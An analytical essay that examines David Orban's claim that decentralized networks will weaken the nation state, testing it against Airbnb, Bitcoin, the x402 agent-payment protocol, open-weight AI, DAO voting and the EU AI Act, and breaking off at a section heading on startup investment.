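# David Orban on decentralization, network society and the governance of AI

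## Orban's network society and the claim that it weakens the nation state

David Orban, a Hungarian investor, author and speaker, argues that technologies organized as networks are taking over work that nation states now do. He calls the result the network society, in which distributed networks rather than centralized hierarchies perform the basic functions. He set out the idea in a manifesto whose fourth version dates from September 2014, and much of what he has said since about money, regulation and artificial intelligence builds on it.

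Orban studied physics, worked as an AI developer and then started companies in Europe and the United States. He told *Amazing Block's Podcast* in 2021 that he later joined the team that designed Singularity University, a Californian institution that teaches fast-growing technologies and their effects on business, and that the manifesto came out of that experience. He built several organizations around it. Network Society Research is a London non-profit that studies and promotes the idea. Orban recalls in *Location, Location, Location* that Network Society Labs was a global network of blockchain consulting groups. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers so that no single party can alter it. Network Society Ventures is a seed fund, which invests in companies at their very start. *David Orban*, a profile by the speaker agency Champions Speakers, dates his chairmanship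 of the supervisory council of SingularityNET, a decentralized AI project, to 2019. In July 2021 he became managing advisor of the blockchain advisory firm Beyond Enterprizes (2021), which then counted more than 60 partner projects.

Orban has invested in and advised the kinds of projects he recommends. The Syndicate's *Blockchain, Isolationism, Space Exploration and the Future of Nations*, the notes to a podcast for investors, credits him with holding Bitcoin since 2010 and with stakes or advisory roles in Blockchain Capital, Bancor and Swarm Fund. He has also had a role in Bitnation, a project presented as a voluntary nation without borders. In *Announcing Network Society Ventures*, Orban (2016) said the fund would "catalyze and harvest the enormous financial upside" of the shift to decentralized networks. The eight sectors he listed for investment are the eight pillars of the manifesto,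 with "learning" in place of "education". A forecast that a trend is unstoppable draws money to the trend, which is a reason to check it against evidence from outside his circle. His investments don't make the argument wrong, since people who believe a forecast often put money on it.

### Three neighbouring ideas

The phrase "network society" predates Orban's use of it, and sociologists mean something else by it. The Dutch sociologist Jan van Dijk, interviewed in Mandiner's *Tech Companies Have Become a Threat To Our Democracies* (2021), defines it as a society in which media networks and social networks together organize every domain of life. Manuel Castells, the Spanish sociologist who made the term famous in the 1990s, uses it to ask who holds power in such a society and how others can contest it. He discusses these questions in his interview in HIIG's *Power and counter-power in the digital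 society* (2018). Neither man's definition implies that the state declines.

Balaji Srinivasan's "network state" differs from Orban's network society, which has no founder or territory and does not need diplomatic recognition. Gitcoin's *Network Nations* quotes Srinivasan's definition of a network state as a close-knit online community that can act together, crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. His book, *The Network State*, compares the state's founder to a startup founder, who should be slow to give power away, and relies on members' freedom to leave as the check on him.

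Orban and Srinivasan share a hostility to political authority over networks that August traces to early internet pioneers such as David Clark. In 1992 Clark declared that "we reject kings, presidents and voting" and trusted "rough consensus and running code".

### What "decentralized" can mean

Much of Orban's case depends on the word "decentralization", which can refer to at least three things: how many machines there are and in how many places, how many parties own them, and how many parties make the decisions that bind everyone else. A system can be decentralized in one of these senses and centralized in another. A bank with data centers in twenty countries has many machines but one owner and one board, and a company with a million small shareholders still has only one board.

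Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar distinction in an essay that appeared as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He separated the number of physical computers in a system from the number of people or organizations that ultimately control them, and added a third property, whether the system's interface and data behave as one object or as many. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in blockchains, goes further and argues that only the spreading of power should be called decentralization, since engineers already call the spreading of machines redundancy or fault tolerance. Usage is not settled, and Vergne (2021), in *Decentralized vs. Distributed Organization*, reserves "decentralized" for dispersed communication and calls dispersed decision-making "distributed". He notes that an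 organization can have either without the other.

Orban does not draw these distinctions in the manifesto. They matter because his claim about the nation state is about who makes decisions. A million rooftop panels may change who sells electricity, but whether they change who governs depends on who sets the rules for running them.

### The manifesto

Stripped to its premises, the argument of the manifesto runs as follows.

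1. Several technologies are growing exponentially at the same time.
2. They have a structure in common: they are decentralized and organized as networks, while present-day society is centralized and hierarchical.
3. They can perform the basic functions of the nation state, and with better results.
4. The nation state therefore comes under unprecedented pressure.

Orban's argument rests on a view of history he calls the Fundamental Thesis, which holds that wide social and economic change happens only once a technological foundation exists that can sustain it. He put this more bluntly to Ruffilli in *Technology generates the society of the future*, an interview for the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* from about 2018, saying that technology comes first, then society, then politics, the reverse of what people usually suppose.

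The eight "pillars" are the functions in question. He pairs each with the technology that he expects to transform it.

| Pillar | Technology | Change Orban expects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Solar panels | Scattered installations replace large coal, oil, gas and nuclear plants |
| Manufacturing | 3D printing | Complexity costs nothing extra, so value goes to the designer and not to the factory's owner |
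| Food | Plant labs, vertical gardens, printed meat | Output grows with the volume of a building, not the area of a field |
| Health | Quantified Self (tracking one's own body with apps and sensors) | Personal prevention gains on hospital treatment |
| Education | MOOCs (online courses open to very large numbers) | Lifelong, customized learning challenges schools and universities |
| Finance | Bitcoin and other "mathematical currencies" | People gain an alternative to central banks and financial institutions |
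| Security | Trust platforms such as Airbnb | Verification and reputation do work that police do now |
| Policymaking | Open data, direct democracy | Direct participation puts pressure on representative politics |

Policymaking regulates the other seven pillars, a relation Orban calls recursive. If rule-making stays where it is, a parliament can still decide who may sell solar power, rent out a flat or hold Bitcoin, and the other pillars can change only as far as it allows. His argument therefore depends on this pillar more than any other, but he develops it the least. He says that politicians face problems they often do not understand, and that new platforms let larger groups take part directly. He does not propose a voting rule or protections for the outvoted, or say who would count as a member of a political community without borders.

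### Power and institutions in the interviews, 2017 to 2019

In talks and interviews over the following years, Orban was more specific about where he expected a fight. In *Scaling decentralization*, a short post from early 2017, he still wavers between a cautious and a confident version of the thesis. He writes that a networked structure "has a chance" of outcompeting a hierarchy, then in the next sentence calls the transformation unstoppable. As evidence, he cites the falling cost of trying out a business idea. He claims that startups became more capital-efficient by three orders of magnitude in twenty years, but his own example, a test whose cost fell from $10 million to $100,000, shows a gain of two.

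Orban made the claim most fully in *YPO London 2017*, a talk to company heads in London that November. Asked about borders, governments and taxes, he said that solar energy, free global communication, Bitcoin and the ability to form groups regardless of geography were already creating a system that competed with the nation state. "There will be conflict," he said, and it must not be violent, adding that states in the past had not hesitated to slaughter their own citizens. He gave Greece as an example of the conflict already under way, claiming that Greek law forbade solar installations without a connection to the national grid.

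Orban did not see companies as the natural successors to nation states. He said in the same talk that states view the large corporations that hold data as monopolies to regulate or break up, but also want the data for themselves. He proposed systems in which no single party accumulates enough data to be worth raiding. When Ruffilli remarked that Facebook, with 2.2 billion users, was already a powerful supranational organization, Orban replied that it was "supranational but centralized", and that centralization creates the weaknesses that Edward Snowden's disclosures had exposed. He told Ruffilli that states would resist the network society and that history suggested they would lose.

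Orban was mistaken when he said in that interview that a traveller leaving Italy could not take more than €10,000 along. European rules require travellers to declare cash of that amount but do not forbid carrying it. He went on to ask what would happen if the money were in Bitcoin. His broader point still holds, because a memorized password is harder for a state to detect than a suitcase of cash, but it is more about how states monitor money than whether they ban people from moving it.

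Orban's attitude to governments in these years was mixed. In London he praised American regulators of self-driving cars for revising their rules every year in conversation with the industry. He also told the audience that he had signed an open letter calling for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which only states could enact and enforce. By the end of 2019, in an episode that B2B IQ Network (2019) summarized, he was still illustrating decentralization with much the same examples as in the manifesto: solar energy, digital manufacturing, personalized health and peer-to-peer learning.

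### Airbnb and the police

In the London talk, Orban also says that Airbnb and Uber compete with hotels and taxis, but that their real competitor is the police. The claim has some merit. Strangers rent houses to each other without involving the police, and the exchange usually goes well because each has a public record and wants to protect it. Airbnb's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists over 5 million hosts and more than 2.5 billion guest arrivals, a scale of private dealings that no police force supervises.

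But reputation among peers is only part of what makes those stays safe. Airbnb scores risk, runs watchlist and background checks in some jurisdictions, keeps a safety line open and covers hosts for up to $3 million of property damage per stay. About 13,000 outside workers handle most of its support contacts. All this is a good deal of central administration, and although many different people own the homes, the company controls the rules. It runs the platform primarily on Amazon's cloud, and Airbnb's founders together hold a majority of the votes. By the share counts in the filing, the class of stock that carries twenty votes a share makes up under a third of the voting shares but about 89 percent of the voting power.

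The platform also cannot fully replace a police force, since it can ban a violent guest but not arrest him. It can operate only where governments allow it. In 2023, New York City passed rules that the company describes as a de facto ban on short-term rentals.

Orban's answer to Ruffilli about Facebook also applies to Airbnb, which is supranational but centralized. If that disqualifies Facebook as a model for the network society, it is hard to see why it should not also disqualify Airbnb, the manifesto's example for security. Michael Seemann described the general pattern at about the time of the manifesto, in *The Kontrollverlust of the Nation-State and the Rise of the Platforms* (2015). He agrees with Orban that nation states are losing control (*Kontrollverlust* is German for loss of control), and argues that much of that control passes to platforms. On this account, the state weakens, but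 something other than Orban's network society takes its place.

Orban later suggested a more charitable reading. In 2021 he said that Coinbase, a company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers, deserved its success even though purists complain that it is centralized. He argued that ordinary people cannot be expected to master the tools, any more than he can be expected to repair his own car. On this reading, central companies are a temporary stage, useful until decentralized software becomes so easy to use that people no longer notice it. That may be right, but a company that has collected the users, the data and the votes has every reason to make the stage permanent, and Orban does not explain what would end it.

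### Solar panels and Bitcoin

Solar power is a better example for Orban, at least by number of machines. Unlike nuclear reactors, solar panels work on a household roof, and a household that owns its panels and a battery depends less on a utility. In 2017 his fund invested in Sun Exchange, a South African leasing platform that, according to Teaserclub's *Network Society Ventures*, lets people own solar equipment peer to peer. That spreads ownership further, although a single company again runs the platform.

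Ownership and control of solar power are less widely spread than the picture of rooftop panels suggests. Much of the world's solar capacity is in large plants owned by utilities and investment funds, and these plants feed the same grids as the coal stations did. The vast majority of panels are made in China, so a country that replaces imported oil with solar may stop depending on a continuing flow of fuel but start depending on one supplier of equipment. That is probably a good trade, because a panel keeps working for decades after a trade dispute begins, but it is still a relation between states. Orban's complaint about Greece, if he had the law right, also weakens his own premise, because the technology was available and a legislature decided how people could use it.

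The three counts differ even more for Bitcoin. In 2021 Orban described mining, the computation that secures Bitcoin's record and earns new coins, as happening all over the world, and he predicted that together with solar energy it would end the dollar's privileged role in the oil trade. (He would have preferred to call it "weaving", since the miners jointly hold the fabric of transactions together.) The machines are in many countries and have many owners. But a small miner working alone might wait years for a reward, so most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the proceeds. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into a new block, and a handful of pools produce most of the blocks. Miners can switch pools in minutes if an operator abuses the position, which is a real check and a better one than Airbnb's hosts have, but there are still far fewer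 people making the decisions than there are machines.

In 2021 China, until then home to the largest share of Bitcoin mining, banned it. The network's total computing power dropped steeply, then recovered within months as miners set up elsewhere, notably in the United States. As Orban would have predicted, the ban did not stop Bitcoin. But China could still stop mining on its own soil, and the miners who left came under the authority of other states.

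### Were these ever the state's functions?

The manifesto describes all eight pillars as basic functions of the nation state, which is doubtful for food and manufacturing. Outside planned economies, governments have rarely grown food or made goods themselves. They subsidize farmers, inspect slaughterhouses and set tariffs, and they could subsidize and regulate vertical gardens too. Farming was also spread among hundreds of millions of owners long before vertical gardens, and plant labs that need a good deal of capital could well concentrate that ownership. A MOOC may offer excellent teaching, but control over what students learn is more centralized than in the state schools it replaces. A state school system has thousands of teachers in thousands of places, while a MOOC lets one lecturer reach a hundred thousand students through one company's website.

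Energy, health and education are mixed cases, in which the state sometimes provides the service, sometimes pays for it and nearly always regulates it. The claim matters most for finance, security and policymaking, because issuing money, using force and making law are core functions of the state. Even among these functions, the list omits taxation and the courts. *Network Nations: Reclaiming Sovereignty in the Digital Age*, which is otherwise friendly to non-territorial communities, divides sovereignty into territory, population, institutions and recognition by others. A technology can take over many services without affecting any of these. Orban wrote that external security rests less on traditional military forces than on "e-borders" and sound data management, and that contemporary wars were luckily few. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, that seems the least durable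 passage in the manifesto.

States can also use the same tools. An example from Orban's own London talk is Waze, a navigation app that collects traffic data from its users' phones and shares it with city governments. The cities can then plan with better information, which makes them more capable. Open data, his technology for the policymaking pillar, is very often data that a government has collected and chosen to publish. *(Libertarian) decentralised Web3 map* makes the broader point that large technology firms have taken on surveillance and map-making, which governments used to do, without dismantling the structures of state sovereignty.

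Orban has a good reply to most of this: a state can come under pressure without disappearing. A government that must now compete with Bitcoin for its citizens' savings, and with other countries for residents who can work remotely, has lost some power even if it keeps its army, courts and seat at the United Nations. New York's rules on short-term rentals can also be read this way, since the city legislated because the platform had changed the housing market without its consent. Taken literally, the fourth premise requires only that states be under this kind of pressure, and on the evidence of finance and platforms it is right.

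Orban sometimes makes a stronger claim. In the Fundamental Thesis, new technologies undermine the pillars that support the state, and the network society is the result. In 2021 he predicted that the division of the world into nations would look more and more "untenable, ridiculous, arbitrary". The spread of machines and ownership is not enough to support this claim. Decisions would also have to move away from governments without passing to a company. Finance is the only one of the eight pillars for which he can point to a working system with no company at its center.

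## Blockchain payments and decentralized AI

Bitcoin lets strangers send each other money without a company in the middle, and Orban has built a broader claim on it. In *The Evolving Architecture of Value, Technology, and Human Purpose*, he writes that programmable value, his term for money and assets that software can hold and transfer under coded rules, "turns cooperation itself into a technical property". The text is undated, but it mentions a payment protocol that came into use in 2025. He reasons that conflict was the default for most of history because aligning interests across tribes or nations was hard, and that people can now engineer systems in which everyone who joins gains. If he is right, software could give strangers a way to make binding arrangements without a state behind them, which the manifesto lacked.

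### One sale, with and without an intermediary

Suppose Ana in Lisbon wants to buy a used camera for $200 from Ben in Nairobi, whom she has never met. If she pays first, he may keep the money, and if he ships first, she may keep the camera. An escrow company can solve this by holding Ana's money while Ben ships the camera, then paying him, minus a fee, once she confirms that it works. If Ana complains that the box held a brick, an employee looks at the photographs and decides who gets the $200. Both must trust the company to stay solvent and judge fairly, and it can refuse to serve either of them.

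A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. It can hold the money instead of the company. Ana sends $200 in cryptocurrency to the contract, which pays Ben when she signs a message of acceptance and refunds her if thirty days pass without one. Ben can read these rules and see the money before he ships. This is a gain, especially for the 2 to 4 billion people who, by Orban's estimate, have no reliable access to banks.

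But the contract can't verify what is in the box. Ana can receive a perfect camera, stay silent for thirty days and get her money back. If the programmer reverses the default, so that Ben gets the money after thirty days, Ben can mail a brick instead of the camera. A data feed from the courier would confirm that a parcel arrived, but not what was in it. Ana and Ben could also name an arbitrator whose signature settles disputes. They would then have to trust a person again, but the arbitrator would have less power than the escrow company, because the code can limit the arbitrator to choosing which of them gets the money.

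Cooperation is a technical property, in Orban's sense, only when both sides of a trade exist on the blockchain. In that case, a contract can swap one digital token for another so that either both transfers happen or neither does. Orban's example of tokenized real estate, in which many people buy small shares of a building, only partly meets this condition. The contract can reliably transfer a share, but a land registry and a court decide whether the share gives its holder any claim on the building.

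Even people who want software agents to trade through smart contracts keep a place for human judgment. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes that AI agents deposit tokens, which they would automatically lose for misconduct. If an agent contested a large penalty, a panel of people would review the case.

### Why Orban wants agents to pay in cryptocurrency

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone, may need to buy data or computing time as it works. Orban considers it "meaningless" to ask whether an agent should use a credit card and calls cryptographic payment the only suitable architecture, but he says little about why. The best case for his view is probably that an agent has no passport to open a bank account with, while a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, and that agents may make thousands of tiny purchases from sellers they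 never deal with again.

He points to x402, a protocol from Coinbase. It revives code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* and Cloudflare's *x402* describe the same sequence:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a page of market data.
2. The server responds with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the currency and the address to pay.
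3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server verifies the payment, usually through a service called a facilitator, which then submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator never holds the money.
5. Once the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers the page and a receipt.

The seller gets the money before the buyer gets the page, and none of these steps provides for a refund, so the buyer has less protection than Ana had. This hardly matters when a cheated agent loses one cent and can go elsewhere, but it would matter for a large job. Developers are working on that case separately. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, lists an escrow standard for agents' jobs among emerging standards.

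In a 2024 interview, published as Beyond Enterprises' *Innovation At The Intersection of AI and Blockchain*, Orban objected to paying card processors 2 to 3 percent. For a page priced at one cent, the obstacle is the fixed charge, since the percentage would be a negligible few hundredths of a cent. At 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, a common American rate for online payments, the card fee is about thirty times the price of the page. Coinbase handles a seller's first 1,000 x402 transactions each month for free and then charges a tenth of a cent for each, which is a steep but workable 10 percent of the page's price.

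The advantage shrinks if the buyer comes back. An agent that reads 10,000 such pages in a month owes $100. Under x402, the seller would pay Coinbase $9 in fees, while a single card charge at the end of the month would cost $3.20. So x402 suits one-off purchases between strangers, but a regular customer is cheaper to bill monthly by card. Cryptocurrency firms also see the benefit of combining payments, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, offers a service that bundles many signed payments into one settlement.

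Card companies are adapting too. According to the blockchain data company Dune, Visa has released a tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line, and has contributed a card-based specification to a rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo. Orban's "only" is therefore too strong. His other examples don't support it either. He praises M-Pesa in Kenya and UPI in India for letting people buy sugarcane or bananas by phone without card networks, but a telephone company runs M-Pesa and a national payments body runs UPI. They are good evidence that a country can do without Visa, but not that it needs a blockchain.

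### Who uses x402, and who controls it

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, and describes a rapidly maturing field. The count is a poor guide to demand, because facilitators cover the network fees and anyone can inflate it almost for free. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all, and traced which wallets had funded which. In 21 percent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group. Another 64 percent moved between linked wallets, which may be fake activity or a company's internal bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues could establish only that between $188,000 and $20.3 million of the total was independent trade. The range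 is so wide mostly because blockchain records show little about who is paying.

The x402 payment protocol works, but few AI agents seem to need it yet. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, examined $25.6 million of payments that looked like real commerce and attributed between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of it to AI agents. His test may miss some agents, since it treats any that keep paying the same price as ordinary scripts. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that x402 volume fell 93 percent during 2026.

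Payments over x402 are also less decentralized than Bitcoin. By Hodge's count, 99.6 percent of the value moves in USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze in a user's wallet. Ling and colleagues found one dominant facilitator on each of the two blockchains they studied, and Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve addresses under American sanctions. The Linux Foundation now governs the x402 standard, so no single company owns its rules. Still, Orban's praise for a settlement layer "outside the control of any single nation" fits Bitcoin much better than the digital dollars that agents spend.

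### Cars without an Uber, and robots without a bank

In the 2024 interview Orban asked whether, once self-driving cars are common, it would be better for people to organize them in networks than to rely on a single provider like Uber. The cars would communicate and make tiny payments to each other. That would take care of payments, but Uber also sets prices, decides who may join, and handles complaints and insurance. Someone would have to decide which cars are safe enough for the network and who compensates a cyclist hit by one of them. A cooperative of car owners could do this and be a real alternative to Uber, but its members would have to agree on rules for governing it as well as a payment protocol.

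When people ask what cryptocurrency is for, Orban's favourite answer is to describe thousands or millions of robots exploring the asteroid belt and trading propellant, raw materials and communication bandwidth. They can't use banknotes or wire transfers, so they will need something verifiable, machine-readable and decentralized, which "may or may not be called blockchain". The example depends on the robots having different owners, which he doesn't state, because a company that owned them all could simply assign the propellant. With many owners his case is good, although the ledger would have to tolerate long delays, since light can take more than forty minutes to cross the belt.

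Orban had a real company in mind, Planetary Resources, which planned to mine asteroids. When it failed, the blockchain company ConsenSys bought its assets in 2018 (Orban misdated this to about three years before the interview) and took on its chief executive. Orban was delighted, since the purchase seemed to be exactly what he had been predicting, and he called the chief executive to ask about the plans. "I have no idea," the man told him. "I don't know why they bought us." Orban concedes that the purchase "wasn't necessarily very meaningful".

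### AI on a phone and AI anyone can download

Orban also applies the term "decentralized" to AI itself. His example of centralized AI is ChatGPT, which runs in its maker's data centers. Users have little recourse if the company closes their accounts. He says that speech recognition on a phone happens on the device, so billions of people already use decentralized AI.

Orban is right if decentralization is measured by the number of machines, and the phones belong to their users. But one company, usually Apple or Google, trains the speech model, decides which languages it covers and replaces it with the next update. The user gains privacy and a tool that works offline, but has no say over it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an example closer to what Orban wants, in which a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps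 the recordings with the communities that gave them.

Open-weight models spread control more widely because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights, and a model's maker can't switch it off. To count as open source, a model must also come with its training data and code, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*. With only the weights, users can modify a model but can't rebuild it or fully check what went into it.

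Users give up some capability for this control, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, also found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

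A delay of only a few months supports Orban's view that advanced AI need not stay with a few providers, but only with respect to who can use the models. Very few organizations can train such models, and the strongest open ones are far too large to run on a phone. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that no arrangement of local institutions can undo this concentration of production, but that hospitals, insurers and professional bodies can still limit how AI companies' products are used.

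The safety objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. If a hosted model turns out to help criminals, its maker can block accounts or withdraw it, but once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the maker can only publish a better version and hope they switch. The worry is practical, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

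Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replies that closing the models creates a worse danger. He argues that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than people who use it through a restricted service, and that licensing would reserve full access for a few companies. He adds that weights are just numbers, so thieves will copy them anyway, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. The ease of copying also counts against open release, because it makes a mistaken release permanent. But a three-month lag between closed and open models gives some warning, because a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model that its maker can still restrict. It is doubtful that three months is long enough to repair the world's software.

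When the host of the 2024 interview asked Orban about the risks of AI in a decentralized system, Orban talked about ancestors who feared sabre-toothed tigers and about how different societies balance fear and daring. He did not say what anyone should do about a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers.

### "There is a perfect role for centralized AI"

Corey Billington, a venture investor also on the panel, raised the sharpest challenge in that conversation. He said founders had pitched him a great many projects combining AI and blockchain over two years, and none had impressed him. He saw no need to "bolt on" a blockchain. Orban mentioned SingularityNET, the decentralized AI project he advises, but declined to name a product that would change Billington's mind. Instead, he described how a capable team might find one.

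Billington then narrowed his point, saying that AI could be useful to blockchains but that not every AI project needs its own token. Orban totally agreed and went further. He said there is "a perfect role for centralized AI" because every nation state will want a sovereign AI under its total control, just as it needs its own electric grid. He expected some 200 states to become captive customers.

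This is a large concession, because in the manifesto electricity is the first function to leave central control, and here the grid is his model of something a state must keep. A government with its own capable AI could collect taxes, watch its borders and plan its services better, and so compete more strongly with any network society. Open weights may even help it, since a state that can't afford to train a leading model can download one and run it on its own machines. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland went further, training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and code to everyone.

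Orban returned to Billington's challenge with the concrete example of healthcare. Hospitals can't freely share patients' records, and he expects zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, to get around the problem. This is a better answer than the asteroid robots because hospitals have this problem today. Such a proof could show that a hospital ran a particular model on a particular record without disclosing either, but it couldn't show that the diagnosis was correct.

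### Who votes on the rules

Payment systems have the same limit. They can fix who pays whom, how much and on what conditions, and cap what an agent spends, but they can't verify that the model being paid for is safe. A contract could withhold a developer's money until a testing laboratory signs a certificate, but safety would then depend on the laboratory's tests and on whoever chose the laboratory. Even for the payments themselves, Hodge points out that x402 does not establish who is responsible for what an agent buys.

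So somebody has to make judgments and change the rules when they turn out badly. Blockchain projects usually give this job to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, in which token holders vote on code changes and spending. Holders normally get one vote per token.

On Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, as few as three voters on average held a majority of the votes cast, according to an earlier measurement cited in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own data, from September 2025, only about 19 percent of Compound's tokens were registered to vote. Delegation is meant to help by letting holders assign their votes to someone more active. But Messias and Ide (2025) found in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that a popular website for choosing delegates sorts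 them by their existing voting power, which draws more votes to delegates who already have many.

Figures on token ownership can overstate concentration if they include destroyed tokens and tokens that the governance system itself holds. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) shows that excluding these lowers one measure of concentration for the exchange Uniswap by 38.7 percentage points, from 73.8 percent. The Compound figure avoids this problem because it is based on votes cast, and destroyed tokens can't be used to vote.

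Token voting is closer to a shareholders' meeting than to the direct democracy that Orban's manifesto hoped for. That may be acceptable for a lending service whose users can take their money elsewhere, but it is a bad way to decide whether a powerful AI model is safe, because the people the model might harm may not own any tokens. Chaffer suggests capping each participant's votes. But a blockchain identifies wallets rather than people, so a rich holder can get around the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets. A cap works only if someone can verify that each wallet belongs to a different person, and the institutions that verify identity for whole populations today are mostly governments.

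## Why Orban distrusts precautionary regulation

Orban doubts that governments are good at judging in advance whether a powerful technology is safe, although they are the obvious candidates because they can identify their citizens and force companies to comply. He mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, which holds that possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. Strong versions put the burden of proof on the innovator. His objections, which don't depend on each other, come mostly from the 2024 interview and the undated panel talk in which he praised programmable value.

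### Foresight

In the Beyond Enterprises interview, Orban said that politicians are supposed to tell voters they can foresee the effects of unexplored technologies. "Unfortunately, it's not true," he added, with some sympathy for their position.

The history of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, partly supports his view. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, which are the kind of AI that most people now use. The Parliament and member states added that chapter when they revised the text, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

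But developers and investors can't foresee these effects either. If nobody knows what a technology will do, nobody knows that it is harmless, so the argument from ignorance doesn't settle whether a government should allow it. That depends on how bad it would be to allow a harmful technology or block a useful one. Many useful rules also need no forecast, such as a duty to report serious accidents or to compensate the people injured in them.

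*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, also accepts that AI is hard for non-expert legislators, but proposes giving the people AI affects a share of the decisions, through bodies such as citizen assemblies. This is close to the direct participation Orban hoped for in his manifesto. Citizens probably wouldn't predict the future any better than politicians, but they might notice sooner when something is going wrong.

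### What Europe asks innovators to prove

In the 2024 interview, Orban compared the United States, China and Europe. The United States, he said, is likely to make as many mistakes as possible and then find out what doesn't work, through the courts or by cleaning up the mess. China had already published several hundred pages of AI rules that clearly set out what developers may not do. He put Europe in the middle but described its standard as the hardest to meet. Under the precautionary principle, he said, a company has to prove that its product will cause no harm, which is "an impossibly high barrier".

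A ladder could not meet that standard either, but the AI Act does not set it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, with different rules for each. In 2026 the EU amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The current dates are as follows.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
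| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2, 2025 |
| Unacceptable, added in 2026 | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Ban | December 2, 2026 |
| High, by use | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit scoring | Testing, traceability, human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| High, inside regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | Testing, traceability, human oversight | August 2, 2028 |
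| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026, with a grace period to December 2 for some existing systems |
| Minimal | Spam filters | None | No date |

General-purpose models have their own chapter, which has applied since August 2, 2025. The summary of the high-risk duties comes from CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy.

A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to test it for errors, keep records and let a person overrule it. It must also look for foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It won't have to prove that the software will never reject a good candidate. The outright bans are stricter, since a company can't escape them by proving that its product is safe, but they resemble the clear list of prohibitions that Orban attributes to China.

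A better complaint about the Act is that companies can't yet tell what will satisfy it. A company that follows the official technical standards is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for writing those standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly gave Brussels more time. One can agree with Raposo without thinking that Europe requires proof of harmlessness.

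Orban makes a stronger case against precaution in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI and Robots*, a talk he gave in Dubai in September 2025. Human drivers kill about a million people a year, he says, so a self-driving car need not be perfect, and the question is how much better than a human it has to be. If a car would halve road deaths and a regulator keeps it off the road until its maker proves it harmless, people die because of the delay. This is a good reply to the strong precautionary principle, under which regulators count the harms of the new technology and ignore those of the old one. It is a weaker reply to the AI Act, because finding out whether the car is safer than a human requires testing and record-keeping.

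### Napster

Orban says in the panel talk that regulation has repeatedly stifled new technologies, and gives Napster as an example. Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy music files from each other's computers. He thinks it might have become a decentralized layer for all media if it had been allowed to mature.

Copyright litigation, rather than a technology regulator, closed Napster. Record companies sued it within months of its launch, and in 2001 a federal appeals court largely upheld an order against it. Nobody had required Napster to prove anything before it launched, and tens of millions of people had used it by the time of the ruling. This is the American method Orban described in the interview, in which a society finds out through the courts what doesn't work. Napster's closure is therefore poor evidence against precaution, though it does show that a country can stop a technology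 without precautionary rules.

The court could stop Napster because the service was only partly decentralized. Users kept the music on their own machines, but the company ran the index that listed who had which song. Later systems, notably BitTorrent, could work without a central index and survived years of lawsuits. So something like Orban's decentralized layer did mature, although most listeners eventually chose Spotify and other central services that pay for licences. The lawsuit probably delayed legal online music by several years, a much smaller loss than he suggests.

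### Who may invest in a startup

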